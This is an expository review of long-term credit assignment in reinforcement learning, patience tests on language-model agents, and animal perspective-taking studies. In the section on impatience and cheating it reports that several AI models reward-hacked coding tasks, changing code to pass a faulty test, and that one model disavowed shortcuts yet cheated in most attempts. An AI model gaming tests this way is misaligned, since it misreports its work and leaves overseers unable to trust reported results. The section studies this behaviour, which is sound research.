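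In the Atari game Bowling, the reward comes 200 frames after the first action that contributes to it. Agents trained with PPO alone averaged 56 points, and those with RUDDER added averaged 192. Bowling was one of four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues picked out for their long delays. The advantage was much smaller over all 52 games they tried. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23.

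In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) train a network to express each reward as a sum of contributions from the current situation and earlier ones. The agent gets a reward at the door only in episodes where it picked up the key, so the network learns to attribute a large contribution to picking it up. The agent receives this contribution, called the synthetic return, as an extra reward as soon as it has the key, long before it reaches the door.

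In a gridworld version of Key-to-Door, the agent spends 15 steps in the room with the key, then 60 steps among apples worth 1 point each, and then has 10 steps to open the door for 5 points. IMPALA, a standard agent, learned to collect the apples but not to fetch the key consistently. With synthetic returns, it learned both. The method also reached human performance in the Atari game Skiing in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous best agent, though results varied considerably between training runs. One weakness is that the method credits situations that predict a reward, even if they didn't cause it. If several situations predict the same reward, any of them may get the credit.

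### Memory length and credit assignment length

Temporal Value Transport relies on memory to assign credit, so a better memory alone might be enough to solve credit assignment. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* by measuring the demands on memory and credit assignment separately.

They define a task's memory length as the smallest number of recent observations needed to predict the next reward and the next observation as well as the full history does. They define credit assignment length in a given situation as the smallest number of future steps over which the best action brings strictly more reward than any worse action. The length for the whole task is the largest such number that an optimal agent encounters. In Invest, an agent that pays Green is 3 points down until the repayment arrives, so its decision has a credit assignment length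 of about 30 steps. For Blue, the length is about 90 steps.

Ni and colleagues then built two mazes that differ in only one of these lengths. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the start which of two goals is correct, walks down a long corridor and has to turn toward that goal at the end. It loses a little reward for each step it falls behind schedule, so it can learn to walk down the corridor from immediate feedback, but it needs memory to make the correct turn. In the Active T-Maze, the clue is one step behind the starting point. The agent has to step back to see it, and this is rewarded only at the end of the episode.

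Ni and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers, networks that can refer directly to any stored observation. In the Passive T-Maze, transformer agents succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the Active T-Maze, both kinds failed at 250. The researchers ruled out poor exploration as the cause because the agents did reach the end of the corridor. Transformers helped with credit assignment over about 100 steps, especially with more layers, but extra layers made no difference at longer delays. Ni and colleagues concluded that transformers improve long-term memory but not long-term credit assignment.

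That conclusion may be premature, because the agents in the active maze had less practice at remembering as well as a harder credit assignment problem. In the passive maze the agent sees the clue in every episode, but in the active maze it sees the clue only after stepping back. Stepping back is useless until the agent has learned to use the clue, and it gets few chances to learn this until it steps back regularly. Starting half the training episodes at the clue would give agents that practice while still requiring them to learn the first step. The definition of credit assignment length also ignores variation in the rewards received during the delay, and that variation was decisive in Hung and colleagues' tasks.

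### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work shows that 250 steps was not a general limit. In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a memory that turns each step into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. They used corridors of 200 to 600 steps. A transformer agent was optimal at every length in the passive maze but did worse in the active one, as in the earlier study. MATE did well in both. However, Hwang and colleagues changed the observations and rewards, and reported the better of two training runs. Their LSTM agents also did about as well as MATE in the active maze at lengths up to 400 steps, well beyond the point where Ni and colleagues' LSTM agents failed, so the new version may be easier.

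Memory tests have become harder too. *Memo* (2025) uses a T-Maze with a 2,000-step corridor, in which a recurrent version of its agent learned much less stably than the transformer-based one. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether agents can replace old information, not just retain it, as they pass through a series of corridors in an Endless T-Maze. GTrXL, a transformer agent, failed at tasks that clearly required replacing old information. It also had trouble with some easier versions, possibly because its training is unstable when rewards are rare, so forgetting may not be the only cause of its failures.

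Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) address credit assignment directly in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, where they try to separate causes from coincidences. Their method replays an episode in simulation, replacing some actions with others the policy might have chosen and keeping the original events wherever the replay follows the same course. It then averages the effect of these replacements on the total reward. One of their test environments has two branches, one where the last action decides the reward and one where a coin flip does. They found that none of the prominent existing methods assigned credit fully correctly there, while theirs did.

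A language model can supply some of the missing knowledge. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) have Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the record of an episode and list the earlier events that best explain each outcome. Their algorithm then moves the reward to those events. They tested it in Crafter, a game of gathering resources and making tools, after combining the rewards for technological achievements into a single reward at the end. PPO stayed close to random play. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the new method scored about twice as much as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model. This shows that credit assignment was a large part of the difficulty, but the agent didn't discover by itself which events led to which outcomes. The language model had probably learned from its training text that making a tool requires materials. *Retrospective In-Context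 Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a language model to assign credit in hindsight, and one of its tests is a ten-cell corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other.

Key-to-Door is still difficult for some methods. *Look Back* (2026) uses a simplified version with 43-step episodes, on which one comparison method scored 40.3%, with a spread of 18.8 points across runs.

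The same problem arises when language models are trained on tasks with many steps. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that giving every step the final reward reinforces useless actions in successful attempts and discourages useful ones in failed attempts. GRPO, a popular training method, saves computation by omitting the separate network that estimates values, but it also loses the step-by-step signal. *AgentOPSD* (2026) notes that methods like RUDDER can restore this signal only by adding another model or many more trial runs. Its own method gets a signal for each turn from a single extra pass through a teacher model.

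### Valuation, memory or credit

When an agent doesn't collect a late reward, there are at least three possible faults. The reward may not be worth the wait at the agent's discount factor (valuation), the agent may have lost information it needs (memory), or it may not have linked the reward to the right action (credit). Each needs its own control, and Red in Invest shows what these could look like:

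| Possible fault | Control | For Red in Invest |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Compare the discounted values at the γ used in training | Check whether γ was above about 0.987 |
| Memory | Keep the necessary information in view | Show how long it will be until the banker returns |
| Credit | Pay the discounted value of the late reward immediately | At γ = 0.99, pay 8.21 points as soon as the agent hands over 7 |

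If γ was high enough and the agents accepted Red with the countdown, they probably had trouble keeping track of time. If they accepted Red only when the reward was immediate, they probably had trouble with credit assignment. Forced-choice trials would still be needed to check that the agents had tried Red often enough to learn from it.

Some of the failures in this section already have such controls. In Hung and colleagues' Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colored square without having to look for it, collects apples for 450 steps and then picks the matching color. An LSTM agent performed at chance. An agent with a larger memory solved the task even at γ = 0.96, a discount factor that makes learning from rewards 450 steps away practically impossible. The task only required remembering the color and learning from a reward that quickly followed the choice, so the LSTM agent failed because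 it didn't remember the color.

Key-to-Door shows a clear failure of credit assignment. Fetching the key carries no penalty, so it is the better choice even if γ makes the later reward tiny. The agent also doesn't need to remember anything at the door, because walking toward it is right whether or not it has the key. When Hung and colleagues reduced the variation in the apple rewards, even LSTM agents with γ = 1 learned to fetch the key. These agents did worse with more variation, although the delay and their memory were the same.

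A failure of credit assignment can also look like impatience. In a gridworld from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, an agent can run away from a bomb and earn small rewards, or visit the bomb first to defuse it. Visiting the bomb brings a small penalty with each step but gives a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. All the agents had γ = 1, so they didn't discount the late reward. Even so, ordinary temporal-difference learning needed steeply more episodes to solve the task as the delay grew. A tester who stopped the training early could have seen an agent that kept choosing the small immediate rewards, and no increase in γ would have helped it.

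## Patience in agents built on language models

A prompted language model has usually finished training before a test begins, so the points it earns in the test don't change its network. In a marshmallow test, the marshmallow and the delay exist only as text, and the model processes a sentence about a one-minute wait as quickly as one about a year. The tester can't look up a discount factor and has to estimate it from the model's choices, as with people. The marshmallow test and the Sally-Anne test are also almost certainly in the model's training text.

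### Twenty minutes of text

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2025), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran the marshmallow test 19,200 times on agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. An agent could eat its marshmallow at any time, which earned 1 point and ended its run, or wait the full 20 minutes and earn 2. Each minute, it wrote down a thought, could ask itself a limited number of questions, and then had to answer either "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait".

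The agents were in groups of six, and their prompts varied in four ways. Some agents saw what the rest of their group had chosen, while others decided alone. Some had to question themselves before deciding, while others could choose whether to do so. The prompt also gave each agent an age (child, adult, senior or none) and an attitude to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none). There were 64 combinations, with 300 agents in each.

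Manakina and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting at each minute. The hazard is the chance that an agent eats in a given minute if it has waited until then. Of every 1,000 agents, 125 ate at the first opportunity, another 116 ate later, and 759 waited to the end. The hazard was 12.5% at the start and averaged less than 1% per minute afterwards. It probably fell partly because the agents most likely to give in had already done so, as in Sukumar and colleagues' model of willpower.

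The reported median time to eat, 14.8 minutes, doesn't fit these numbers. Three quarters of the agents never ate, so there is no time by which half of them had eaten. The figure can't be the median among those that did eat either, because 52% of them ate at the first opportunity. Manakina and colleagues probably calculated a median for each combination of prompts, counted agents that never ate as lasting to the end, and then averaged the results. That would explain why the figure isn't a whole or half minute, and why it is halfway between the medians for isolated agents (15.22) and for those that saw their group (14.41). The mean waiting time, also 14.8 minutes, is sound, because the agents that lasted all 19 counted minutes contribute 14.4 minutes of it.

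*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, by the same researchers, then extended the design to eight models and 84,540 runs. Both studies compare conditions using odds ratios. The odds of eating in a given minute are the chance of eating divided by the chance of not eating, and a ratio above 1 means the first condition in the comparison makes eating more likely.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight models |
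|---|---|---|
| Alone, against seeing the group | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Compulsory self-questioning, against optional | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Child, against adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior, against adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Neutral about sweets, against craving them | 0.03 | 0.26 |

An odds ratio of 66.3 is very large. If an adult persona had a 0.1% chance of eating each minute, the matching child persona would have a 6.2% chance. Over 19 minutes, about 2% of the adults and 70% of the children would eat. The effects of company and self-questioning were small by comparison. In the Gemini study, 76.3% of isolated agents waited to the end, compared with 75.4% of those that saw their group. When self-questioning was compulsory, 74.1% waited, compared with 77.6% when it was optional. Across the eight models, the effect of company disappeared.

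The larger study appears to include the original Gemini runs, so the second column isn't an independent check on the first. Both studies report 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of Gemini agents that ate.

When the prompt gave neither an age nor an attitude to sweets, almost every agent waited. This is expected, since two marshmallows are more than one and the prompt mentions no drawback to waiting. These agents had very little to resist, because the temptation came from the persona. An agent told that it is a child who craves sweets plays that role well by eating the marshmallow right away.

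The exact rates are a poor guide to current models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small model even in 2025, when the study appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, and is several generations old as of late 2026. The other seven models include Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which are even older.

### The reasons agents gave for eating

In the larger study, 14,025 agents ate. The researchers collected the last thought each one wrote before eating and had Gemini 3.0 Flash sort these thoughts into seven categories. They checked 200 labels by hand and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Craving accounted for 37.4% of the reasons, weighing costs and benefits for 34.4%, and fatigue for 10.6%.

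Craving made up 42.6% of the reasons the agents gave in the first six decisions but 16.0% in the last six, when fatigue reached 19.7%. Nothing in the set-up could have tired an agent. The researchers think that the models have learned how people write about self-control, or that complaints about a long wait make more sense late in the test. The reasons also matched the personas, with child personas writing mostly about craving (53.8%) and senior personas about costs and benefits (63.8%).

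In the last few minutes of the wait, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral, another small open model, again became more likely to eat the marshmallow. Discounting can't easily explain this, because the second marshmallow gets closer with every minute. The agents may have been following a familiar story in which willpower runs out, or they may have lost track of the rules, since confusion about the rules appeared mainly in late decisions.

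### GPT-4 as a small child

In an earlier experiment, for *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues used personas deliberately. They told GPT-4 that it was Janice, a child aged between two and five, and offered her one candy now or two later. They collected ten answers for each combination of age and delay. When the delay was 15 minutes, Janice chose to wait in 2 answers at age two, 8 at age three, and all 10 at ages four and five. When it was two hours, she chose to wait in 0, 2, 10 and 10 answers, respectively.

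Real children don't change so abruptly. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, which found that children wait less after adults have broken promises, three-year-olds waited 457 seconds on average and four-year-olds 644, out of a possible 900, so many of the four-year-olds must have given in. Coletta and colleagues compared their results with a 1970 study of children aged three to eight, so they had no human data for the two-year-old.

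Variants of the test were used to check whether GPT-4 was only repeating the famous result. GPT-4 answered that five-year-old Janice would take the candy immediately if the later reward was two bitter melons, or if the wait was two years. These answers are hard to explain as pure recall of the experiment. Other answers were less convincing, such as that Janice would wait two months for a second candy. When she disliked bitter tastes and both rewards were bitter melons, GPT-4 had her wait two hours for the second one, in the hope of trading them for something sweet. Each example is a single answer, but they suggest that GPT-4 was making up a plausible story about a child, with a weak grasp of how long the delays were.

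### Twenty-seven choices about money

The Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire measures patience through 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, so it doesn't require the minute-by-minute waiting of the marshmallow test. A scorer finds the value of k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting, that fits the most answers. Taking $54 today over $55 in 117 days implies a k of at least 0.00016, and taking $11 today over $30 in a week implies a k of at least 0.25. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) cites norms of about 0.013 for ordinary adults and 0.025 for heroin users. At a k of 0.013, a sum delayed by 77 days is worth half as much as the same sum today.

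For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the questionnaire to seven models in September 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered it 30 times per condition. To guard against memorized answers and a bias toward one letter, they multiplied the sums by 1.3 in half of the runs, shuffled the questions, and varied which option came first.

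Without any pressure, the models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. Even at the top of this range, money takes about 167 days to lose half its value, so every model was more patient than the human average. Ozer and Nti then tried to make the models impatient:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on k |
|---|---|
| A story of repeated failure and criticism | × 1.4 |
| An instruction to think of itself as under pressure | × 2.8 |
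| The same instruction after the model had already answered once | × 12.6 |

The effect of the story shrank to almost nothing (× 1.11) when Ozer and Nti removed runs in which a model gave the same letter throughout. In a fresh conversation, the instruction affected only Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus. By far the largest change came when the instruction followed an earlier set of answers, and 87% of those conversations moved toward the immediate reward.

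Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. The request for "honest responses for the same questions" may have contributed, because it implies that the first answers were not honest. Repeating the questionnaire without mentioning pressure or honesty would be a useful control. If k rose nearly as much, repetition alone would explain most of the effect.

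A model can also have a low k on the questionnaire and still choose very erratically. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the small open model Qwen3-4B the same questions, but kept changing the later sum to find the point where its answer flipped. The questionnaire gave a k of 0.0025, while the median from the flip points was 0.018, about seven times higher. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including some reasoning models, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew or the delay shrank. For such a model, a k calculated from the questionnaire's 27 answers may not predict its answer to a new question.

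### Impatience and cheating

Ozer and Nti measured patience because criminologists link low self-control, the preference for quick and easy gratification, to crime. They wanted to know whether something similar explains reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its measured score without doing what its designers intended.

Researchers first asked language models about hypothetical shortcuts at work, such as skipping a failing test so that the results look clean. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. When the prompt asked them to assume human impulses, they chose it in 64 of 700, and nearly all of those answers came from DeepSeek or Qwen. The researchers then gave the models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Each model attempted each task six times, under different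 levels of pressure and with or without a warning that a human would review its changes.

| Model | Did k rise under pressure in a fresh conversation? | Cheated, out of 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | no | 83 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | yes | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | 78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | yes | 120 |

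Models that became more impatient under pressure, as measured by a rise in k, cheated in 59% of attempts and the others in 52%, so in this small group the change in patience was almost no help in predicting cheating. Stated intentions were no better a predictor. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical cases but cheated in 86% of its attempts at the real tasks.

The coding tasks don't test delayed gratification, because an agent that changes its code to pass a faulty test isn't giving up a larger reward later. Poor self-control is also unlikely to explain the cheating. The original instructions didn't specify whether the specification or the tests took priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving priority to the specification, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts.

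### Preference, role or recall

Psychologists disagree about how far patience is a stable trait in people. Early studies found that children who waited longer for a treat did much better as teenagers. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) concentrated on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted about a tenth of a standard deviation in achievement at 15. This correlation was half the size of the original one, and it shrank by another two thirds after controlling for family background, early ability and the home environment. Most of the difference in achievement was between children who could wait 20 seconds and those who couldn't. A later reanalysis, *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, used the original method and found significant links between waiting and three of five outcomes. A child's waiting time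 is therefore informative, but much of what it indicates isn't specific to patience. Answers to questions about money are steadier, and Ozer and Nti cite evidence that an adult's discount rate, k, changes little over a year.

The discount rate k, which measures how steeply delayed rewards lose value, is less stable in language models than in people. A single follow-up message changed the models' k more than twelvefold, while heroin users and other adults differ about twofold. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that the language of the question also matters, estimating GPT's yearly discount rate at 172–195% in languages that mark the future weakly in their grammar and 195–221% in those that mark it strongly.

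Ozer and Nti therefore call the models' patience a state, but I think their results fit better with the models playing a role. If the story of failure and criticism had put the models into an impatient state, it should have raised their discount rate, k, without mentioning pressure, but it hardly did. The models changed their answers when the prompt told them what condition to imagine.

In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it was a heroin patient and had it reason before answering. It chose the later sum on 22 of 27 questions, although real heroin users are less patient than other people. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once. In its reasoning, it wrote that waiting might help with its recovery. The model seems to have played a patient from a recovery story rather than one like those in the clinical data.

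Recall probably plays a part too. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between a sooner payment and 20 cents three weeks later. It took the sooner payment until that fell to 16 cents. When asked why it had switched, it described a common human pattern and named hyperbolic discounting. A tester could measure how much recall matters by making waiting, the famous answer, the wrong choice, for example by offering one marshmallow now or half of one after 20 minutes. An agent that still waited would be repeating the lesson of the original marshmallow experiment.

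If the model is instead role-playing a stereotype of a child, then giving the age of an invented creature in the prompt should have little effect, because nothing in the training text links that age to patience. Adding a sentence that these creatures grow more impatient as they age should then make the older ones eat sooner.

Even without a persona, a model may answer as a sensible assistant would. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later. It then calculates the interest rate that best fits their choices and a score for how consistent those choices are. In a control condition, the prompt states the interest rate the user wants. A model that follows any stated rate accurately can do the calculation, so its default rate would show how it chooses when it isn't told what the user wants, though that choice could still reflect a judgment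 about users in general.

To show that an agent has a preference about waiting, a test would have to find a stable switching point, the rate of return at which the agent stops taking the smaller reward now and starts waiting for the larger one. The marshmallow studies of Gemini and the other seven models can't find one, because they used a single pair of rewards and a single delay. A better test would vary both, reword the choices, and add a task in which waiting uses up something the agent needs, such as a limited number of searches. If the agent switched at about the same rate of return in all these versions, a preference would explain its choices better than playing a role or recalling an experiment would.

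In an investment test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and sometimes gave a deadline. When the deadline was two years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 changed its answer every time the order of the options was reversed. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the $20,000, the only payment that would arrive in time, regardless of the order.

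## What another agent has seen: perspective taking and competitive feeding

The tests of patience involve only the agent's own rewards, but in a test of perspective taking, the best choice also depends on what another agent can see. Psychologists distinguish two levels of this ability. Level 1 is working out whether another agent can see an object, and Level 2 is working out how it looks from that agent's position. *Perspective-Taking* gives the example of a 6 lying flat on a table, which a person on the opposite side sees as a 9.

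Perspective taking is easy to confuse with gaze following, which means looking where another agent is looking. An animal can follow a gaze without realizing that the other animal can't see something. Working out what another agent knows also takes memory, because that agent may have seen the food earlier, or left before anyone hid it. Attributing a belief to that agent further requires recognizing that the belief can be wrong.

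### Chimpanzees competing for food

In experiments from the 1990s, chimpanzees seemed not to understand what it means for someone to see. They begged for food from a person with a bucket over the head as readily as from one who could see them. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected that the problem was the set-up, because chimpanzees compete with each other for food and rarely get help finding it.

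*Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment with two chimpanzees in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room. Both could look under their partly raised doors while a person put down two pieces of food. One chimpanzee was dominant and usually took any food it could see and reach. In the most important trials, one piece lay in the open and the other behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often. They had a short head start, and on some trials the dominant's door stayed closed until they had set off, so they could not simply react to its movements. They also behaved as if they knew that a transparent barrier does not hide food.

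This test requires some restraint as well, since the subordinate has to leave food that it can see and would like to eat.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, repeated the experiment with seven chimpanzees, six of which served as subordinates. Like the original animals, the subordinates got more of the hidden food. But they were no more likely to reach first for the hidden piece than for the visible one. They got the hidden piece because the dominant usually took the visible one.

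Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli tested another explanation for any preference for hidden food. Low-ranking chimpanzees often eat along walls, away from dominant animals, so they might prefer food next to any solid object. In one experiment, a barrier either hid a piece of food from the dominant or stood beside it and hid nothing. When the barrier hid the food, the subordinate favored that piece in 9 pairs and the piece in the open in 5. When the barrier stood to the side, the subordinate favored the piece next to it in 10 pairs and the other piece in 4. In a repeat, the splits were 3 to 3 when the barrier hid the food and 6 to 5 when it didn't, so the evidence for this explanation is weak too.

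These experiments tested only six subordinates, so they could easily have missed a modest preference. The two pieces of food were also only 1.25 meters apart, closer than in the original barrier test. According to *Vicarious representation*, later researchers replicated the original result with sufficient controls.

### Remembering who was watching

In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello used a single piece of fruit and two cloth bags as barriers. The fruit was always on the subordinate's side of a bag, so the dominant couldn't see it when the competition began. The experimenters varied what the dominant had seen beforehand. The subordinate watched everything, including whether the dominant's door was open.

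| Condition | What the experimenters did with the fruit | What the dominant saw |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Put it behind one bag | Nothing |
| Control for Uninformed | Put it behind one bag | Where they put it |
| Misinformed | Put it behind one bag, then moved it to the other | Only the first place |
| Control for Misinformed | Put it behind one bag, then moved it to the other | Both places |

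The dominant's door then stayed closed until the subordinate touched the floor of the middle cage. Each of 33 pairs had four trials per condition, and nine animals served as subordinates. The test statistics imply that eight of the nine got more fruit in Uninformed than in its control, and that the ninth did equally well in both. The result for Misinformed was the same. Performance didn't change over the four sessions, so the chimpanzees probably didn't learn the answer during the experiment.

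In another experiment, a dominant watched the baiting. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters sometimes replaced that animal with another dominant that had not seen it. Seven of eight subordinates got more fruit against the replacement than against the original, and none got less. This suggests that they kept track of which animal had been watching.

However, the amount of fruit a subordinate gets also depends on its rival, because a dominant that doesn't know the right bag may try the wrong one first. Whether the subordinate approaches is therefore a better measure of what it has worked out. Subordinates held back significantly more often in the control for Uninformed than in Uninformed itself. The differences for Misinformed (p = 0.109) and for the replaced rival were in the same direction but not significant.

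There is a simpler explanation for the Uninformed result. In its control condition, the subordinate had just seen a dominant peering under the door and may have been too frightened to go for the food. Hare and colleagues reject this explanation because the subordinate saw the dominant in both Misinformed and its control, yet did better in Misinformed. But the significant difference there was in how much fruit the subordinate obtained, and it could have obtained more because the dominant went to the wrong bag.

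A further experiment used two pieces of fruit, and the dominant had seen only one of them in its final place. The subordinates showed no significant preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues noticed that dominants had begun to follow the subordinate to whichever bag it chose, doing so in 34% of trials, which made what the dominants had seen less important. The chimpanzees may also have had trouble keeping track of two pieces at once.

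Hare and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees have Level 1 perspective taking and can remember what a rival saw. They suggest that a subordinate may "rewind the tape" and act as if the dominant were still looking at the earlier scene. The Misinformed condition resembles the Sally-Anne test, but a subordinate can succeed without attributing a false belief if it works out that the dominant doesn't know where the fruit is now. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes a later assessment by Call and Tomasello that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, but probably not one that includes false beliefs.

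### The behavior-reading objection

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that competitive feeding tests like these can't show even this much. Their argument has four steps:

1. An animal can't observe that a rival sees something. It can observe only the rival's position, the direction of its head and eyes, and whether anything is in the way.
2. In these tests, the observable facts determine whether the rival saw the food. For example, the dominant saw the fruit go behind the bag only if its door was open.
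3. The same facts predict what the rival will do. Dominants go for food that they have faced with nothing in between, and a chimpanzee that lives in a group has many chances to learn this.
4. An animal that attributes seeing must infer it from these facts and then predict the rival's behavior. An animal that has learned the regularity can predict the behavior directly from the facts, and will make the same choice.

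So passing the test doesn't show whether an animal attributes seeing. Predicting others' behavior directly from observable cues is called behavior-reading. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives a typical rule: the other agent will approach an item if its eyes are open and its body faces the item. According to Michelson and colleagues, Penn and Povinelli would accept as evidence only behavior that requires an animal to infer a mental state. Penn and Povinelli proposed two tests that might provide such evidence. One is a more systematic form of competitive feeding, with training stages and at least eight conditions designed to control for other explanations.

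Michelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to scrub-jays, which hide food and later move it if another bird was watching. A jay could do this by remembering which bird's head had pointed at which hiding place. Michelson and colleagues also cite computer models that reproduce this behavior without any theory of mind. A simulated bird might become stressed when others watch it, and hide its food again whenever it is stressed. Such a model shows that the behavior doesn't require attributing knowledge to other birds, but not that real jays manage without doing so.

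Tomasello and Call (2006) reply in *Do chimpanzees know what others see* that these explanations are ad hoc. Skeptics have to propose a new behavioral rule for each experiment, rarely with any evidence that the animals have had the experience needed to learn it. To explain the transparent barrier result, they have to suppose that chimpanzees have learned separately how rivals behave behind clear materials. Captive animals could have learned this, but an explanation becomes less plausible with each such rule it needs.

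In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) consider a proposal by Andrew Whiten the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. Whiten suggests looking for an intervening variable, a single internal state that many cues can produce and that affects many responses. An animal with five cues for seeing and four responses needs 20 rules to connect each cue directly to each response, but only nine connections if they all go through one state. An animal that immediately uses a new cue for all its old responses probably has such a state. A skeptic can still say that the state represents a clear line from the rival's eyes to the food, not the rival's experience of seeing.

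### Goggles and peepholes

A stronger test would use a situation in which the animal has never observed how others behave, as Penn and Povinelli's other proposal does. The animal tries on several visors, some of which are opaque, though it can tell which ones only from close up. It then has to judge what a person wearing one of the visors can see. It knows from experience how each visor affects its own sight, but has never watched anyone else act while wearing one.

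Karg (2015) describes a version for infants in which some tried on an opaque blindfold and others tried on a trick blindfold that they could see through up close. An experimenter then put on a blindfold and turned toward an object. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold followed the experimenter's gaze less often, so they seem to have used their own experience to judge whether the experimenter could see.

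Karg's team then gave chimpanzees close-up experience with opaque and see-through objects. During the test, all the objects looked opaque from where the chimpanzees sat. The chimpanzees used their experience to judge what a person could see when they were competing with that person for food, but not in a gaze-following task. This fits the view that chimpanzees show these abilities mainly in competition. But one success and one failure are weaker evidence than two successes, and researchers proposed that view partly to explain earlier failures. Dogs tested with unfamiliar barriers didn't use their own experience to infer what others could see.

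Ravens, like jays, guard their food when others are watching. Bugnyar and colleagues tested whether they also do this when they can't see a competitor. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. The researchers then played the sounds of another raven from that room while the test bird hid food. The birds guarded their food when the peephole was open but not when it was closed. No rival was in view, so they could not have been reading its gaze. Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, ask whether such a bird is simulating another mind, using its own experience as a model, instead of theorizing about it.

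A skeptic can still offer other explanations. A raven might treat an open peephole as a small window, having learned long ago that noises from behind open windows are associated with theft. A chimpanzee might learn from handling an object only that it blocks the line between eyes and food, then apply this to a rival without any idea of what seeing is like. A skeptic who gives the second explanation concedes a good deal, however, because a chimpanzee that can apply a fact about its own eyes to a rival's is no longer relying on what it has learned from watching rivals.

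### An artificial subordinate

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on a simplified version of the food competition. Only the subordinate learns. It starts at the left edge of a gridworld, facing east, and the dominant and one piece of food appear at random inside a 5 × 5 area. The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can't see the food, and loses 1,000 if the dominant can. It also loses 0.1 points per step, and an episode ends after 100 steps if it hasn't eaten. The dominant never takes the food. Its position and the direction it faces only determine whether the subordinate is rewarded or penalized for eating.

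Both agents have a 180-degree field of view. The subordinate receives grids that mark the objects it can see, along with a code for the direction the dominant is facing. It also has a memory, because it can lose sight of the dominant or the food when it turns.

Labash and colleagues compared two forms of input to see which makes the task easier to learn. The allocentric form is a fixed map with north at the top, and the egocentric form shows everything relative to the agent's own position and direction. They also compared compass movement commands such as "north" with relative ones such as "forward".

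Labash and colleagues first used supervised learning to train a network to judge whether the dominant could see the food. With the map, the network was more than 90% accurate after four passes through the examples. With the egocentric view, it reached only about 83% after 20. The map network also had fewer pictures to learn, so its higher accuracy may not mean that maps are better suited to perspective taking. The dominant's position and direction and the food's position can form 2,400 arrangements. On the map, each arrangement looks the same wherever the subordinate starts, but the egocentric view changes with the starting position, giving about 11,200 different pictures. If Labash and colleagues split the examples at random, nearly every arrangement in the map network's test set had also appeared in its training set.

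When the agents had to learn from reward and walk to the food, the order was reversed. Agents with an egocentric view and relative movement learned quickly. Tested on every possible starting arrangement, they took the food in 93.38% of the cases where it was safe and left it in 99.3% of the cases where the dominant could see it. Agents that had a map and moved by compass direction scored 78.49% and 95.89%, and those with a map and relative movement scored about the same.

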